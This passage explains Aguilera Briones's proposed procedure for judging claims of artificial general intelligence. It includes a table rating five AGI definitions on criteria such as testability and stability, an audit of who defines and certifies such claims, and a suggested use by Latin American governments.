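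The most elaborate remedy is an agreed procedure for judging claims. Aguilera Briones proposes rating each definition on five criteria, without adding the ratings together:

| Definition | Testable | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear standard of comparison | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
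| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks's ten domains | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. The 2019 contract would have looked bad in such an audit because OpenAI supplied the definition, stood to gain from the verdict and had the power to declare it.

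Aguilera Briones applies the procedure to the claim that AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks. The claim can hold under the definition in the first row if people accept the choice of tasks. It fails under Hendrycks's definition, which also uses a well-educated adult as its standard, because the systems tested in 2025 lacked long-term memory. The procedure does not settle which definition is right, but it shows that the disagreement is over whether "many tasks" is enough.

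For a contract or a law, officials could then adopt one definition and appoint an independent judge. This would turn Gallie's sport into an ordinary championship with points and a referee. Everyone would know who had won, even if supporters still argued about who had played best.

The audit procedure is untested. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that other people might score them differently. Governments that rely on definitions written abroad may have the most to gain from it. The paper cites a regional index covering 19 Latin American countries, which account for about 6.6 per cent of the world's output but receive only 1.12 per cent of its investment in AI. A ministry in one of these countries could use the audit to reject a company's declaration of AGI as grounds for a purchase or a regulation, without having to build a large model itself.
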